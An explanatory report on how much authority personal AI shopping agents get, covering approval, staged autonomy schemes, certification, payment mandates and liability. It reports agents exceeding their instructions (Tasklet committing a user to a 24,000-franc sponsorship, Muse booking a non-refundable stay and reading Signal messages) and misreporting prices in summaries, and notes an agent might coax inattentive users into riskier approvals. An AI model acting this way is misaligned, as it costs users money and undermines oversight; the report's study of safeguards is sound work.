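The argument from consent would hold even if agents never made a mistake. Suppose a woman tells an agent to buy her a grey sofa for under £800. It buys one for £780, and when the sofa arrives she sees that the arms are too high to lie against. The agent followed every instruction, but she never agreed to this sofa, because there was no particular sofa to agree to when she gave the instruction. She had settled the colour and the price, and left the rest to the agent without thinking about what that included. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* points to the same gap between instruction and consent in the keyboard sale.

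A longer instruction might not have helped the woman with the sofa. People often find out that they care about the height of the arms by looking at sofas, and she had left the looking to her agent. If the agent stops at the checkout and shows her a photograph, she has a chance to notice the arms before it buys the sofa.

Companies can also use a permission for more than the user had in mind. A Meta employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had not connected to Muse. *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how testers from Signal and the AI Now Institute, working with Reuters, reproduced the behaviour. On Android, Muse was reading the messages through its permission to see the phone's notifications. Meta replied that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant.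 That may well be true, but the employee did not know she had agreed to let Muse read her Signal messages.

Still, people delegate choices all the time without feeling wronged. Someone who asks a friend to bring a £10 bottle of wine has accepted whichever bottle the friend picks. Under agency law, an agent's actual authority includes whatever he can reasonably infer from his instructions, so a budget probably does count legally as permission to choose within it.

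The consent argument is therefore strong for sofas and holidays, where the options differ in ways that matter to the buyer and are hard to describe in advance, but weak for the brand of milk she chose years ago and usually buys. Amazon's automatic purchase is closer to the milk case, because the user has already picked the product and the price, so little about the purchase can surprise her.

### A speaking slot and a holiday let

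One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny startup in San Francisco, asked his AI agent, Tasklet, to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to bed. While he slept, the agent looked up people connected with the event, texted them and had a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning Heyneman had a slot, but he also had a bill for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) because the agent had agreed to a corporate sponsorship against his instructions.

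The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that Heyneman couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up spending nearly €4,000 to attend. Lee told CBS News that problems like this can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. If that happened here, the agent could have resolved the conflict by asking Heyneman whether to agree to pay 24,000 francs, because only he could say which instruction mattered more.

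Asking Heyneman first would also have had a drawback, because he was asleep. The agent would have had to wait until morning, and somebody else might have taken the slot. That would have been no loss to Heyneman, who couldn't afford it, but it might be a real loss to a user who could and who bought an agent to work overnight.

The other case is reported in much less detail. According to The Straits Times, a Meta employee wrote in an internal post that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Reuters doesn't give the price or explain how the booking happened. Meta described the examples in the story as "isolated incidents".

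Meta says Muse is supposed to ask before every purchase. If the employee's account of the Airbnb booking is right, either the safeguard failed or the software didn't treat the booking as a purchase. Heyneman's loss shows why an agent should have to ask, but the Airbnb booking suggests that an agent may not ask even when the company requires it to. It is safer for the wallet or the bank to hold the payment until the user confirms it, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on the agent asking.

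Other Meta employees said that Muse had made up the prices of things they bought, which cost them money. Approval doesn't prevent this if the agent writes the summary that the user approves. She could approve a price of £40 and be charged £60. In the 1980 false alarm, people caught the error because they could check a separate warning system. A shopper needs a similar independent check, such as a total that comes straight from the seller.

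### The banks' warning and British payment rules

On 22 September 2026, six banks published principles for shopping by AI agents. *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (PYMNTS, 2026) lists them as ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest. In their report, the banks wrote that "consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests". They described customers who fear that an agent will buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose their money to fraudsters, and who don't know whom to turn to if it does.

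The banks warn that an agent might ask for a customer's card details and type them straight into a website, or steer her towards a way of paying that gives her less protection. Criminals might also impersonate an agent or a shop. The banks want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction and to be more open about how it makes decisions, according to *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

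None of the reported proposals would make a person approve each purchase. The banks say customers are enthusiastic about agents, and that they themselves are keen to enable this kind of shopping. NatWest's *Agentic Payments and the Rise of Delegated Commerce* looks forward to agents that search, select and pay for customers under rules and budgets, which is closer to a mandate than to case-by-case approval. Banks also have a business interest to protect, since agents may come between them and their customers. Their warning is therefore good evidence that the worries are widespread, but weak support for requiring approval of every purchase. That advice comes from ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers*, which tells shoppers to require approval before each purchase where the settings allow it, and to check the seller, exact item, quantity, total and payment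 method each time.

British law already favours having a person approve purchases. In *I'm a consumer rights expert*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, Downes explains that fully autonomous agents are not readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale. One of those rules is strong customer authentication, which applies when a user initiates an electronic payment, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). The customer typically has to prove who she is in two ways, such as with her phone and a fingerprint. The rule exists mainly to stop fraud, and the chance it gives her to reconsider is more of a by-product.

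That by-product may not last. In March 2026 the FCA said it would consider whether payments by AI agents need different regulation, which Payment Expert (2026) called the regulator's most concrete commitment on the subject so far. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) followed on 14 July, and firms had until 6 October to reply. Its questions include whether authentication standards should change to suit agents. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the government has already decided to revoke the present authentication requirements so that the FCA can write rules focused on outcomes. The pizza order in November, which ran on a mandate agreed with a bank, gives some idea of what might replace those requirements.

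Per-action approval has a legal advantage over a mandate because it leaves less doubt about what the customer authorized. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says the core issue with payments by agents is deciding when one exceeds the authority the payer gave. There is little to decide when the customer has approved a named seller and a fixed total, but if she set a monthly budget and the agent bought something odd, somebody has to work out what she meant.

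### What shoppers tell pollsters

In a Harris Poll survey of about 1,000 Americans, conducted for Visa in May 2026, only 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. Forestell (2026), Visa's chief product and strategy officer, concludes in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* that consumers will need reliable experience of purchases with a human in the loop before they move to full autonomy.

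He also reports that trust rises to 61% when Visa secures the transaction. Visa sells that service, so the figure also promotes its product. The result fits poorly with the case for per-action approval. Trust rose from 23% to 61% because a familiar company stood behind the payment, which suggests that many of those respondents want protection from loss more than they want to be asked.

Surveys without Visa branding find similar caution. Research by PYMNTS found that half of Americans had made a retail purchase with some help from AI, but only 24% were willing to let an agent shop and pay. In a survey by America's National Retail Federation, reported by Infostart, 6% of people who use AI bought things with it, and 45% said nothing would persuade them to let it do their buying, which presumably includes an approval button. These surveys show that people hesitate to let an agent spend their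 money, but not which acts they would want to approve or how many requests they would put up with.

### Asking less often

That last number matters because people may approve requests without reading them. If an agent asks 40 times a day, its user will probably have stopped reading the requests by midday. Her approvals then protect nobody, but the company can later show her a record that she agreed.

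People who favour approval reply that the agent should ask less often, and about the right things. In The Star, Lee suggests letting an agent draft any number of emails but not send one without approval. Even that rule could require too many approvals. Applied to text messages, it would have made Heyneman approve every message in a long negotiation, whereas a rule against agreeing to pay would have stopped the agent once. Robb gave Muse a similarly narrow rule about pickups after the keyboard sale.

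Narrow rules are easy to enforce at a checkout because the money has to pass through a wallet or a bank, which can hold it whatever the agent has concluded. There is no similar check on a promise made in a chat. Tasklet committed Heyneman during a conversation, and Muse, on Mint's reading of the screenshots, treated the pickup as part of the task. For a narrow rule to work there, the software has to recognise when it is about to make a commitment, and supporters of approval don't want to leave that kind of judgement to it. Marketplaces could avoid this problem by making a sale binding only when the seller taps a button that the agent can't press. Until they do, users have to approve every message if they want to be sure that no promise is made without their approval.

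## The case for widening an agent's authority in stages

Few people would keep approving every message in a Marketplace chat for long. Supporters of graduated autonomy accept those approvals at the start, but want to use them as evidence of whether the agent can be trusted to act alone. If a seller has approved the agent's answers about key layout for a month without changing a word, she can let it send those answers without asking and still require it to ask before giving out her address. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) endorses this approach, on the grounds that agents now take too many steps for people to approve each one. It calls for autonomy to be "earned rather than granted by default", with developers using data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval.

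### The argument as a safety case

Suppose a family wants its agent to reorder groceries. The top claim of a safety case could be that, for the next three months, the agent may reorder 20 listed products from the family's usual supermarket without asking, spending up to £40 a week. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims like this, which hold only under stated constraints, from claims that a system is simply safe. The constraints make the case much easier to argue, because nobody has to show that the agent can handle a £400 order or a shop it has never used.

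The top claim rests on several smaller ones, and each needs its own evidence.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent usually orders the right things | A log of its earlier staples orders, with every correction the shopper made |
| A wrong order costs little | The weekly cap and the supermarket's refund terms |
| The limits hold even when the agent gets something wrong | Tests in which someone tells the agent to overspend and the bank refuses the payment |
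| Someone will notice if its work gets worse | Deliberate errors in some orders, and a count of how many the shopper catches |
| The agent now running is the one that built the record | A list of changes to its model, instructions and tools, with a fresh test after each |

A log of corrections, the focus of most discussion of agents, is worth very little if the shopper wasn't reading the orders. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case that can account for this sort of problem. As well as claims and evidence, it records "warrants", which state what a step in the argument depends on, and "defeaters", which could undo a claim. For the groceries, one warrant would be that the shopper checked each order properly, and a matching defeater would be that she approved most of them without opening them.

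The worked case concerns a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, including after any updates in that time. It concludes that someone could make this case once RobotCorp has put the specified controls in place and gathered the evidence, not that the agent is safe to deploy now. Most personal agents are probably in about the same position.

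### Rules for promotion and demotion

A safety case supports a decision at one moment, but graduated autonomy also needs rules for changing that decision later. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets out such rules in unusual detail. Its system is designed for professionals who want an agent to learn how they work, but the rules would suit a household too.

Authority in their system belongs to a skill, so the same agent can work alone on one task and under full review on another. This is ten Cate's idea about trainee doctors applied to software. A skill passes through four tiers:

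- At Pre-L0, the agent only observes and produces nothing.
- At L0, it writes drafts in isolation, and a person reviews all of them.
- At L1, its drafts are on their way to being carried out, but a person must approve each one first.
- At L2, it acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

Moving from Pre-L0 to L0 takes only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on how often people have had to correct the agent. The system groups its outputs for that skill into windows of N consecutive outputs, and works out a correction rate for each:

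ρ = outputs that a person corrected ÷ all outputs in the window

There are then four conditions.

- C1, net improvement: ρ is lower in the current window than it was three windows earlier.
- C2, low residual correction: ρ in the current window is no higher than a set threshold.
- Q1, the scorer gate: if the system has a validated automatic quality scorer, a set share of the window's outputs must reach an acceptable score. Without such a scorer, this condition drops out.
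- H_auth: a person has explicitly authorised this promotion, and the system has recorded it. H_auth is 1 if so and 0 if not.

Put together, the rule is:

Promote if and only if C1 and C2 and (Q1 or no scorer) and H_auth = 1

The agent therefore can't promote itself, and a user can promote it only if its numbers are good enough. Weber and Taneja leave the size of the window and the thresholds to whoever runs the system.

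C1 requires the correction rate to fall, so an agent that has never needed correction can't pass it, while one that had a terrible month and then recovered passes easily. For simple jobs like reordering milk, a perfect record from the first week is quite likely, so C1 as written would hold back the agents with the best claim to promotion. Waiving C1 whenever the earlier rate was already below the threshold would fix this.

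The system demotes a skill without human approval when its correction rate rises above a second threshold or when the work looks too unlike anything the agent has handled before. To return to the higher tier, the skill has to pass all the tests again and get a new authorisation. This asymmetry seems right, since a needless demotion means the user has to approve a few more actions, while a needless promotion could cost her a lot of money.

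Weber and Taneja admit that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that its reviewer has stopped paying attention. They recommend seeded checks, which occasionally insert deliberate errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. The problem probably gets worse at L2, where nobody reviews each output. Mistakes that people don't notice never enter the correction rate, so the evidence for demoting the agent is weakest when it has the most freedom.

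A rising correction rate is also ambiguous. If a family turns vegetarian, they will start removing chicken from the agent's shopping list, even though the agent is working as well as before. Weber and Taneja distinguish this change in habits from a decline in the agent's performance and from a change in the standard used to judge it. The system should observe more and learn the new habits if the person has changed, but roll back and review more often if the agent has got worse.

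Their pilot tested only part of this. They ran 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, using one language model to write responses and another to score them from 0 to 1. Teaching the system a professional's methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. A shift to unfamiliar topics lowered it to 0.930, with a steeper fall in how actionable the advice was, and a change of technique brought the average back to 0.957. So the monitoring can detect at least one kind of decline. But the pilot involved no promotions or demotions, so it did not test the rules that matter most here.

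### Two other designs

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose a similar scale for companies, called a trust gradient. At the "shadow" level, the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At "assist", a person approves each draft. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts alone and a person spot-checks some of its work. At "full", it acts freely and is audited afterwards. A sales agent might be at "full" for judging whether a customer is worth pursuing but still at "shadow" for negotiating contracts.

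The sampled level fills a gap in *The Digital Apprentice* by keeping some evidence coming in after approvals stop. But Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how good results should raise a skill's level. They say only that a person must make that decision, and that a simple program following fixed rules may lower the level after a severe decline.

Larsen and Moghaddam are most useful on enforcement. In their proposal, the agent can't edit the record of its own authority level, and ordinary code outside the language model checks that record whenever the agent tries to act. This gives some protection against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a page or message that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Planted text might lead the model to act as if it had full authority, but the code would still block the action. The check covers only the skill, not the content of the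 action, so an agent with full authority to reorder staples could still order 40 bottles of bleach. It therefore needs limits on quantity and price as well. Larsen and Moghaddam present the proposal as a position for debate and have not yet tested it.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a more numerical approach that customers can build with AWS products. It scores each agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. New agents start in the lowest tier, where they can only read and list things, whatever their test results. Agents in the top tier, which starts at a score of 91, have full access, and their actions are audited only afterwards.

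To enter a tier, an agent must keep its score at least five points above the bottom of that tier's range for 50 actions. The agent leaves the tier when its score falls to the bottom of the range. The third tier starts at 71, for example, so an agent needs a score of at least 76 to enter it. This gap keeps small changes in score from moving the agent back and forth between tiers.

AWS also sets a separate floor for safety, so a poor safety score alone triggers demotion. Without the floor, an agent with 100 on everything else and only 60 on safety would average 92, which is enough to stay in the top tier. If operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 70.

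| | Digital Apprentice | Trust gradient | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority belongs to | Each skill | Each skill | The whole agent |
| Promotion | Correction tests, then a person's decision | A person's decision | A high enough score over 50 actions |
| Automatic demotion | Too many corrections, or unfamiliar work | A severe decline | A low score, a safety failure or a detected injection |

A single score is a mistake for a personal agent, because buying the right milk fifty times would help it gain access to everything else, including the user's email. AWS's design also mentions no human sign-off on promotion, which may be tolerable for a company with engineers watching a dashboard but seems unwise in a home.

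### Certificates from a third party

These designs all let the agent's owner or operator judge the evidence. Feng and colleagues, whose five user roles run from operator to observer, propose that an outsider judge it and issue an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a private company.

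To get a certificate, a developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case" arguing that it behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and setting. Adding a tool that can change a database would therefore require a renewal, though the certifier could process small updates faster.

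An autonomy case is narrower than a safety case. It could show that an agent always stops at the checkout for approval, but the agent might still choose a bad dishwasher. It would support the sub-claim in a safety case that the limits hold.

The test that Feng and colleagues suggest fits their proposal less well. The certifier would give the agent a task with no human help, then add human involvement until it succeeded, and set its autonomy level by the least help it needed. That measures the agent's capability, but they argue elsewhere that developers should choose autonomy separately from capability. A certifier would also have to check that the agent asks for approval even when it could have managed alone.

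Even so, a certificate could work well alongside a household's own record. The certifier would set the maximum authority the product could have, much as a state sets the conditions on a learner's licence, and each family would decide how much of that authority to give its agent.

### Singapore's framework and early users

Singapore has gone furthest in turning these ideas into official guidance. It launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The current official text, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), reflects comments from more than 60 companies.

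Under the framework, organisations should release agents gradually, starting with trained users, trusted tools or low-risk systems. A person should approve high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and users may be able to add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. IMDA also wants organisations to check on the approvers. If approvers almost never reject anything, or respond very quickly, they may have stopped reading the requests.

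In its section on managing changes, IMDA treats both "autonomy adjustments" and replacing the agent's model as material changes that may need a full governance review. By that standard, promoting an agent by tapping "Allow Always" is a serious decision.

In one of the framework's case studies, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave AI coding assistants to its own staff in October 2025, but kept the assistants away from critical systems and didn't let them connect to outside tools. It is now starting to extend them to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow, and is adding access to approved tools. It also used what it learned in the first phase to cut the number of approvals, by letting agents run some commands freely inside a sealed environment.

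Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings.

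This is sensible, but it isn't quite graduated autonomy, because Dayos fixed the tiers in advance according to the stakes. The agent didn't have to prove itself reliable before it was allowed to reset passwords. Dayos says it will reconsider some of the forbidden tasks as safeguards improve. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a system for running scientific computing jobs, comes closer in principle. Its agents can read anything and edit files in the user's own folders without approval, but a person must approve every job they submit until there is evidence that they can do it reliably without correction. So far, every submission needs approval. Organisations that limit agents by risk are easy to find, but there are few examples of agents being given more authority on the basis of a measured record, though Utah is trying staged authority for prescription renewals.

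### A household agent, stage by stage

In an invented example of how the rules would work at home, Helen shops for a family of four, one of whom has a nut allergy. She orders about 25 items every Friday, about 12 of them staples such as milk, pasta and washing powder. For the first month, her agent only reads her past orders and receipts. It then moves through the four levels of the trust gradient by passing promotion tests from *The Digital Apprentice*.

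| Stage | What the agent does | What Helen does | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Drafts Friday's order | Corrects the draft and places the order herself | No access to the shop or a payment card |
| Assist | Fills the basket and picks a delivery slot | Approves the supermarket's own total before payment | Usual shop and home address |
| Autonomous-sampled | Reorders staples alone | Checks one order in four, picked at random | 20 listed products, £25 a week |
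| Full | Reorders staples alone | Reads a monthly summary | The same products, £40 a week, no price more than 20% above the last one paid |

Only the staples go past the second stage, because prices for things like washing powder mostly stay the same. Helen still approves the rest of the basket each week, since what the family wants for Saturday dinner changes.

The promotion test measures the share of staples that Helen corrects in each window of two weekly orders, or about 24 items, and the threshold is 5%. In the first two weeks of drafts, she corrects three of 24 items (12.5%) because the agent picked the wrong size of milk, forgot the pasta and doubled the coffee. In weeks seven and eight, she corrects one item (about 4%). The rate has fallen and is below the threshold, so the agent passes C1 and C2. It has no automatic scorer. Twenty-four items is a small sample, and it is hard to decide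 how much of a record should justify a promotion.

Helen then has to authorise the change. The agent shows her the eight weeks of corrections on a separate page, when she isn't hurrying to finish an order. About once a month, the app adds something absurd to the basket, such as cat litter for a family without a cat, and removes it before payment. If Helen approves the cat litter, her recent approvals don't count towards the agent's promotion.

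Once the agent orders alone, Helen corrects it when she checks an order or sends something back. Groceries suit this system well because whoever unpacks them will notice the wrong milk within a day or two. An agent that manages a pension could be wrong for years before anyone found out.

If Helen corrects more than 10% of the staples in a fortnight, the agent returns to the assist stage immediately. It also returns there if the supermarket redesigns its website or the agent's maker changes the model, and stays there until it passes a new test. If it tries to exceed the cap or buy an unlisted product, it goes all the way back to drafting, even if the bank blocked the payment. Helen's permission also lapses after three months unless she renews it. None of this leaves the family without food, since after a demotion Helen only has to approve a basket on Friday.

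The agent must always ask before using a new shop, changing the delivery address, starting a subscription, sharing information about the family, raising its own spending cap, editing its list of staples, or accepting a substitute for anything the child with the allergy eats. A spending cap doesn't prevent an unsafe substitution, since a cereal bar costs about £1, and a long record of buying the right milk is no evidence that the agent reads ingredients carefully.

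The order in which the software applies these rules also matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. If the supermarket introduces a new kind of membership that nobody thought to forbid, the agent will have to ask Helen about it.

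### Why supporters prefer stages

Supporters care a lot about where people spend their attention. By the last stage, Helen no longer has to approve pasta and can check the substitutions properly. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) makes the same argument about hospitals. Doctors lose much of the time that AI saves if they must check everything it writes, and a system that raises too many false alarms overwhelms its reviewers. Zabolotnii and colleagues would concentrate the checking on findings where an error could do serious harm. In their scheme, an AI system must also qualify for each step, from raising alerts to making recommendations to taking a limited part in routine work.

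Stages also let mistakes happen while they can do little harm. When the agent doubled the coffee in a draft order, Helen just deleted a line. With broad authority on the first day, it would have made the same mistake with her money. The spending cap is lower when the agent first starts to buy alone, like the limit on a new contracting officer's warrant. If the agent misbehaved in the last stage and nobody noticed for three weeks, the family would lose at most £120.

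This protects the family only from mistakes that show up early. Small orders can reveal that an agent confuses sizes, but they may never include the strange offer or planted message that would cause real trouble. The caps and the permanent gates have to guard against such offers and messages.

The third advantage is that Helen can take the authority back. She can't undo an order that has already arrived, but a weekly cap and a three-month expiry keep the number of such orders small. Authority is much harder to take back from an agent that was given access to every account at once, if only because nobody remembers everything it can reach.

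### Drifting upward without evidence

One objection is that real users won't behave like Helen. If the count restarts at each stage, her agent needs at least 16 weeks after the first month before it can buy milk without asking, and she could skip all of it with one tap. Robb gave Muse its lasting permission during setup, before it had sold anything for him. People may widen an agent's authority because the requests annoy them, and the stages would then reflect their annoyance rather than how good the agent is. Feng and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that an agent with goals contrary to its user's could gradually persuade a user who has stopped paying attention to approve increasingly risky actions.

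Companies can also drift into granting autonomy too early. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that firms trying their system use the time to full autonomy as their main measure, while also tracking how often performance falls and how often they have to reverse course. A manager whose bonus depends on the main measure has a good reason to promote an agent early.

Supporters reply that designers can make drifting difficult. An app could hide the "always" button for a type of action until the agent has a record of doing it well. It could also make permissions expire, much as a broker's discretion over time and price does. In Tencent's coding assistant, one of the cases in Singapore's framework, permission to edit files ends with the session. Permission to run a particular command can outlast the session, but the assistant asks again if a later version of the command looks suspicious.

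I'd expect such measures to slow the drift considerably, but they depend on makers who are willing to annoy their customers.

A company that hides the "always" button for two months may lose users to a rival that offers it on the first day. An outside certifier could remove that pressure by holding every product to the same limit on autonomy, but nobody issues such certificates for personal agents yet.

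Meta's refusal to let users waive approval for purchases at least shows that a maker can keep a restriction that some customers don't want. But the restriction is fixed, and a record of good purchases won't lift it. Meta could fairly easily build a staged version for Marketplace messages. It went through the logs of one keyboard sale with Robb, so it could presumably count how often sellers correct Muse's replies and withhold "Allow Always" until that number is low.

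## The case for broad delegation with refunds and liability

Withholding "Allow Always" until an agent has a good record also holds back people whose agents would have done fine from the start. Some companies would rather let agents buy things early on and focus on fixing the mistakes. Most purchases can be returned, and card networks have settled purchase disputes for decades. A company that has to pay for an agent's mistakes also has a reason to prevent them.

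Payment companies make this case most openly. In June 2026, Visa connected its network to ChatGPT so that the chatbot can buy things as well as recommend them. In an example from Visa executive Jack Forestell, a customer asks for wireless headphones under $150, and ChatGPT finds a pair and buys them (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*). Forestell expects most customers to approve each purchase at first. After a thousand approvals, he suggests, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" This sounds like graduated autonomy, but Forestell mentions no test of whether the purchases were any good.

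In April 2026, American Express went further and promised to cover some of the mistakes. "As commerce becomes more agent-powered, trust becomes the defining factor," Luke Gebb, its head of innovation, said at the time.

The idea that paying for mistakes prevents them comes from legal theory. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a shopping agent, that is often its maker, which can fix an error once for every customer.

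### When a refund is cheaper than a question

Approval takes time on every purchase, while a return takes time only on the wrong ones. Let c be the minutes a buyer needs to check a purchase, p the chance that the agent has got it wrong, and q the share of mistakes that her check would catch. L is the cost of a wrong purchase, also in minutes, including the value of any money she can't get back. Checking is worthwhile when

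p × q × L > c

Suppose checking a purchase takes one minute and catches every mistake, and returning a purchase takes 20 minutes. Checking then saves time only if the agent gets more than one purchase in 20 wrong. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, a household that makes 200 purchases a year would spend 200 minutes checking them all, or 80 minutes returning the wrong ones.

However, if its agent failed 43% of the time, as in Visa's shopping tests, the same household would make 86 returns and spend almost 29 hours on them. The test tasks were presumably harder than reordering washing powder, so the argument may already hold for staples but fail for most other shopping. It also fails for non-refundable purchases, because L then includes the whole price.

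### How a payment mandate works

Nobody can assign the cost of a mistake fairly without knowing what the user asked for. A payment mandate is supposed to record this. Google announced an open standard for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user's permission comes in two linked parts. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and the shop checks it. The payment mandate covers the money, and the company holding the user's card details checks that one, sometimes along with the card network. If the user is there to approve the purchase, it goes like this:

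1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop digitally signs it to fix the contents and the price.
2. The agent sends both mandates to a trusted screen. This screen must run on ordinary code, with no language model involved, so the agent can't talk its way past it.
3. The user reads the basket and signs, typically by unlocking a key stored on her phone.
4. The company holding her card details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
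5. The shop checks that the basket she signed is the one it issued. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for that basket.
6. The agent gets a receipt for the checkout and another for the payment.

If the shopper won't be there to approve the purchase, she signs a set of limits instead. The agent must first restate her request as it understands it, as AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains, and she confirms it with a fingerprint or something similar. Her signed limits name the agent's digital key, so another program can't use them. When the agent finds a basket that fits, it signs with that key and presents both signatures. The shop then checks the basket against her limits on goods, and the card company or wallet checks the payment against her limits on money.

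AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits on spending, including a price range, a total budget, the permitted sellers, and how often and on which dates the agent may pay. In the worked example, the user allows up to $200 at one shop for one hour, and 13 seconds later the agent spends $199. Ordinary code can check all these limits without calling the model. Someone still has to enter the numbers correctly, and another of AP2's examples gives a maximum of 100.50 in a field meant for whole cents.

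Other wishes can't be expressed as a number. An earlier version of AP2 describes a user who wants two concert tickets for under $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. If three blocks of seats fit her request, the seller may call her back to choose or just sell her the cheapest. So the seller decides whether she gets a choice, and it risks losing the sale each time it asks her.

Visa Intelligent Commerce, the system behind the ChatGPT link, works in much the same way. The cardholder adds her card, and Visa replaces the number with a token that only her agent can use. She confirms each instruction to buy with a passkey, a sign-in key tied to her phone. The agent then requests a payment credential for a specific amount at a specific shop, and Visa checks the request against her instruction. When the shop requests payment, Visa checks that the request matches the credential. If passkey setup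 fails, the agent can't create a purchase instruction unless Visa has approved an exemption. But because the credential is tied only to an amount and a shop, the agent could presumably still use it to buy a suitcase in the wrong colour at the right price.

Both systems focus on what the buyer authorised. The Legal Context Protocol, launched in June 2026, adds the seller's terms. Before paying, the agent fetches the terms and checks them against a fingerprint. This is a short code computed from the text, and changing any word changes the code. The fingerprint goes on record with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recompute the code from its copy to prove which terms applied.

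PYMNTS reports that the Legal Context Protocol also halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* contradicts this, describing the protocol as an audit trail that doesn't slow or block a deal. The association is the better source because it helps run the protocol.

PYMNTS gives the example of a traveller who asks for a holiday under $3,000 and whose agent accepts a non-refundable fare. The protocol would let the airline prove that the agent had accepted that condition. This evidence would probably help the airline more than the traveller.

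### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

American law protects cardholders well against thieves, but that protection may not cover purchases made by an AI agent. Federal rules cap a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. A use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Someone who connects her card to an agent and tells it to shop has given it at least some authority. Similarly, under the debit card rules, a payment by a person to whom the customer gave her card does not count as unauthorised unless she has told the bank that the permission has ended.

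These rules were not written for software, and it is uncertain how a court would apply them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) notes that courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. Kiplinger compares an agent that buys the wrong thing to a person you gave your card to. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, told the magazine, "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility."

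A shopper can't easily get out of a purchase her AI agent made by arguing that no human agreed to it. Almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract that nobody reviewed. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* welcomes this, because companies would also be bound by the better subscription prices that agents negotiate. The act also lets a person undo some mistakes she makes when dealing with someone else's software, such as ordering ten of something instead of one, but it doesn't clearly cover mistakes made by her own agent.

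Shops also risk chargebacks. If a cardholder denies authorising a payment, the bank can take the money back from the shop unless the shop can show that she did. Davis Wright Tremaine expect shops without an accepted form of proof to use their fraud controls, which would block many agents. Mandates would provide that proof, which helps explain why payment companies are so keen on them.

Forestell says Visa will settle disputes over agents' purchases by asking, as usual, whether the customer meant to buy and whether the shop processed the sale correctly. He accepts that both answers could be yes and that "something happened in the middle". An agent's mistake is such a case. He says Visa is changing how it captures data to prevent the problem, but this leaves open who pays when it occurs.

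American Express answers that question, at least for some customers. Its terms in *The next generation of commerce* cover purchases that deviate from an instruction the cardholder has authenticated. The agent must be registered with American Express and have sent it that instruction. The customer must first try to return the item, if possible. The company may reject claims over subjective requests, such as "best" or "really nice". Only U.S. cards are covered. The terms still describe the cover as coming "in the future", although Kiplinger treats it as already available.

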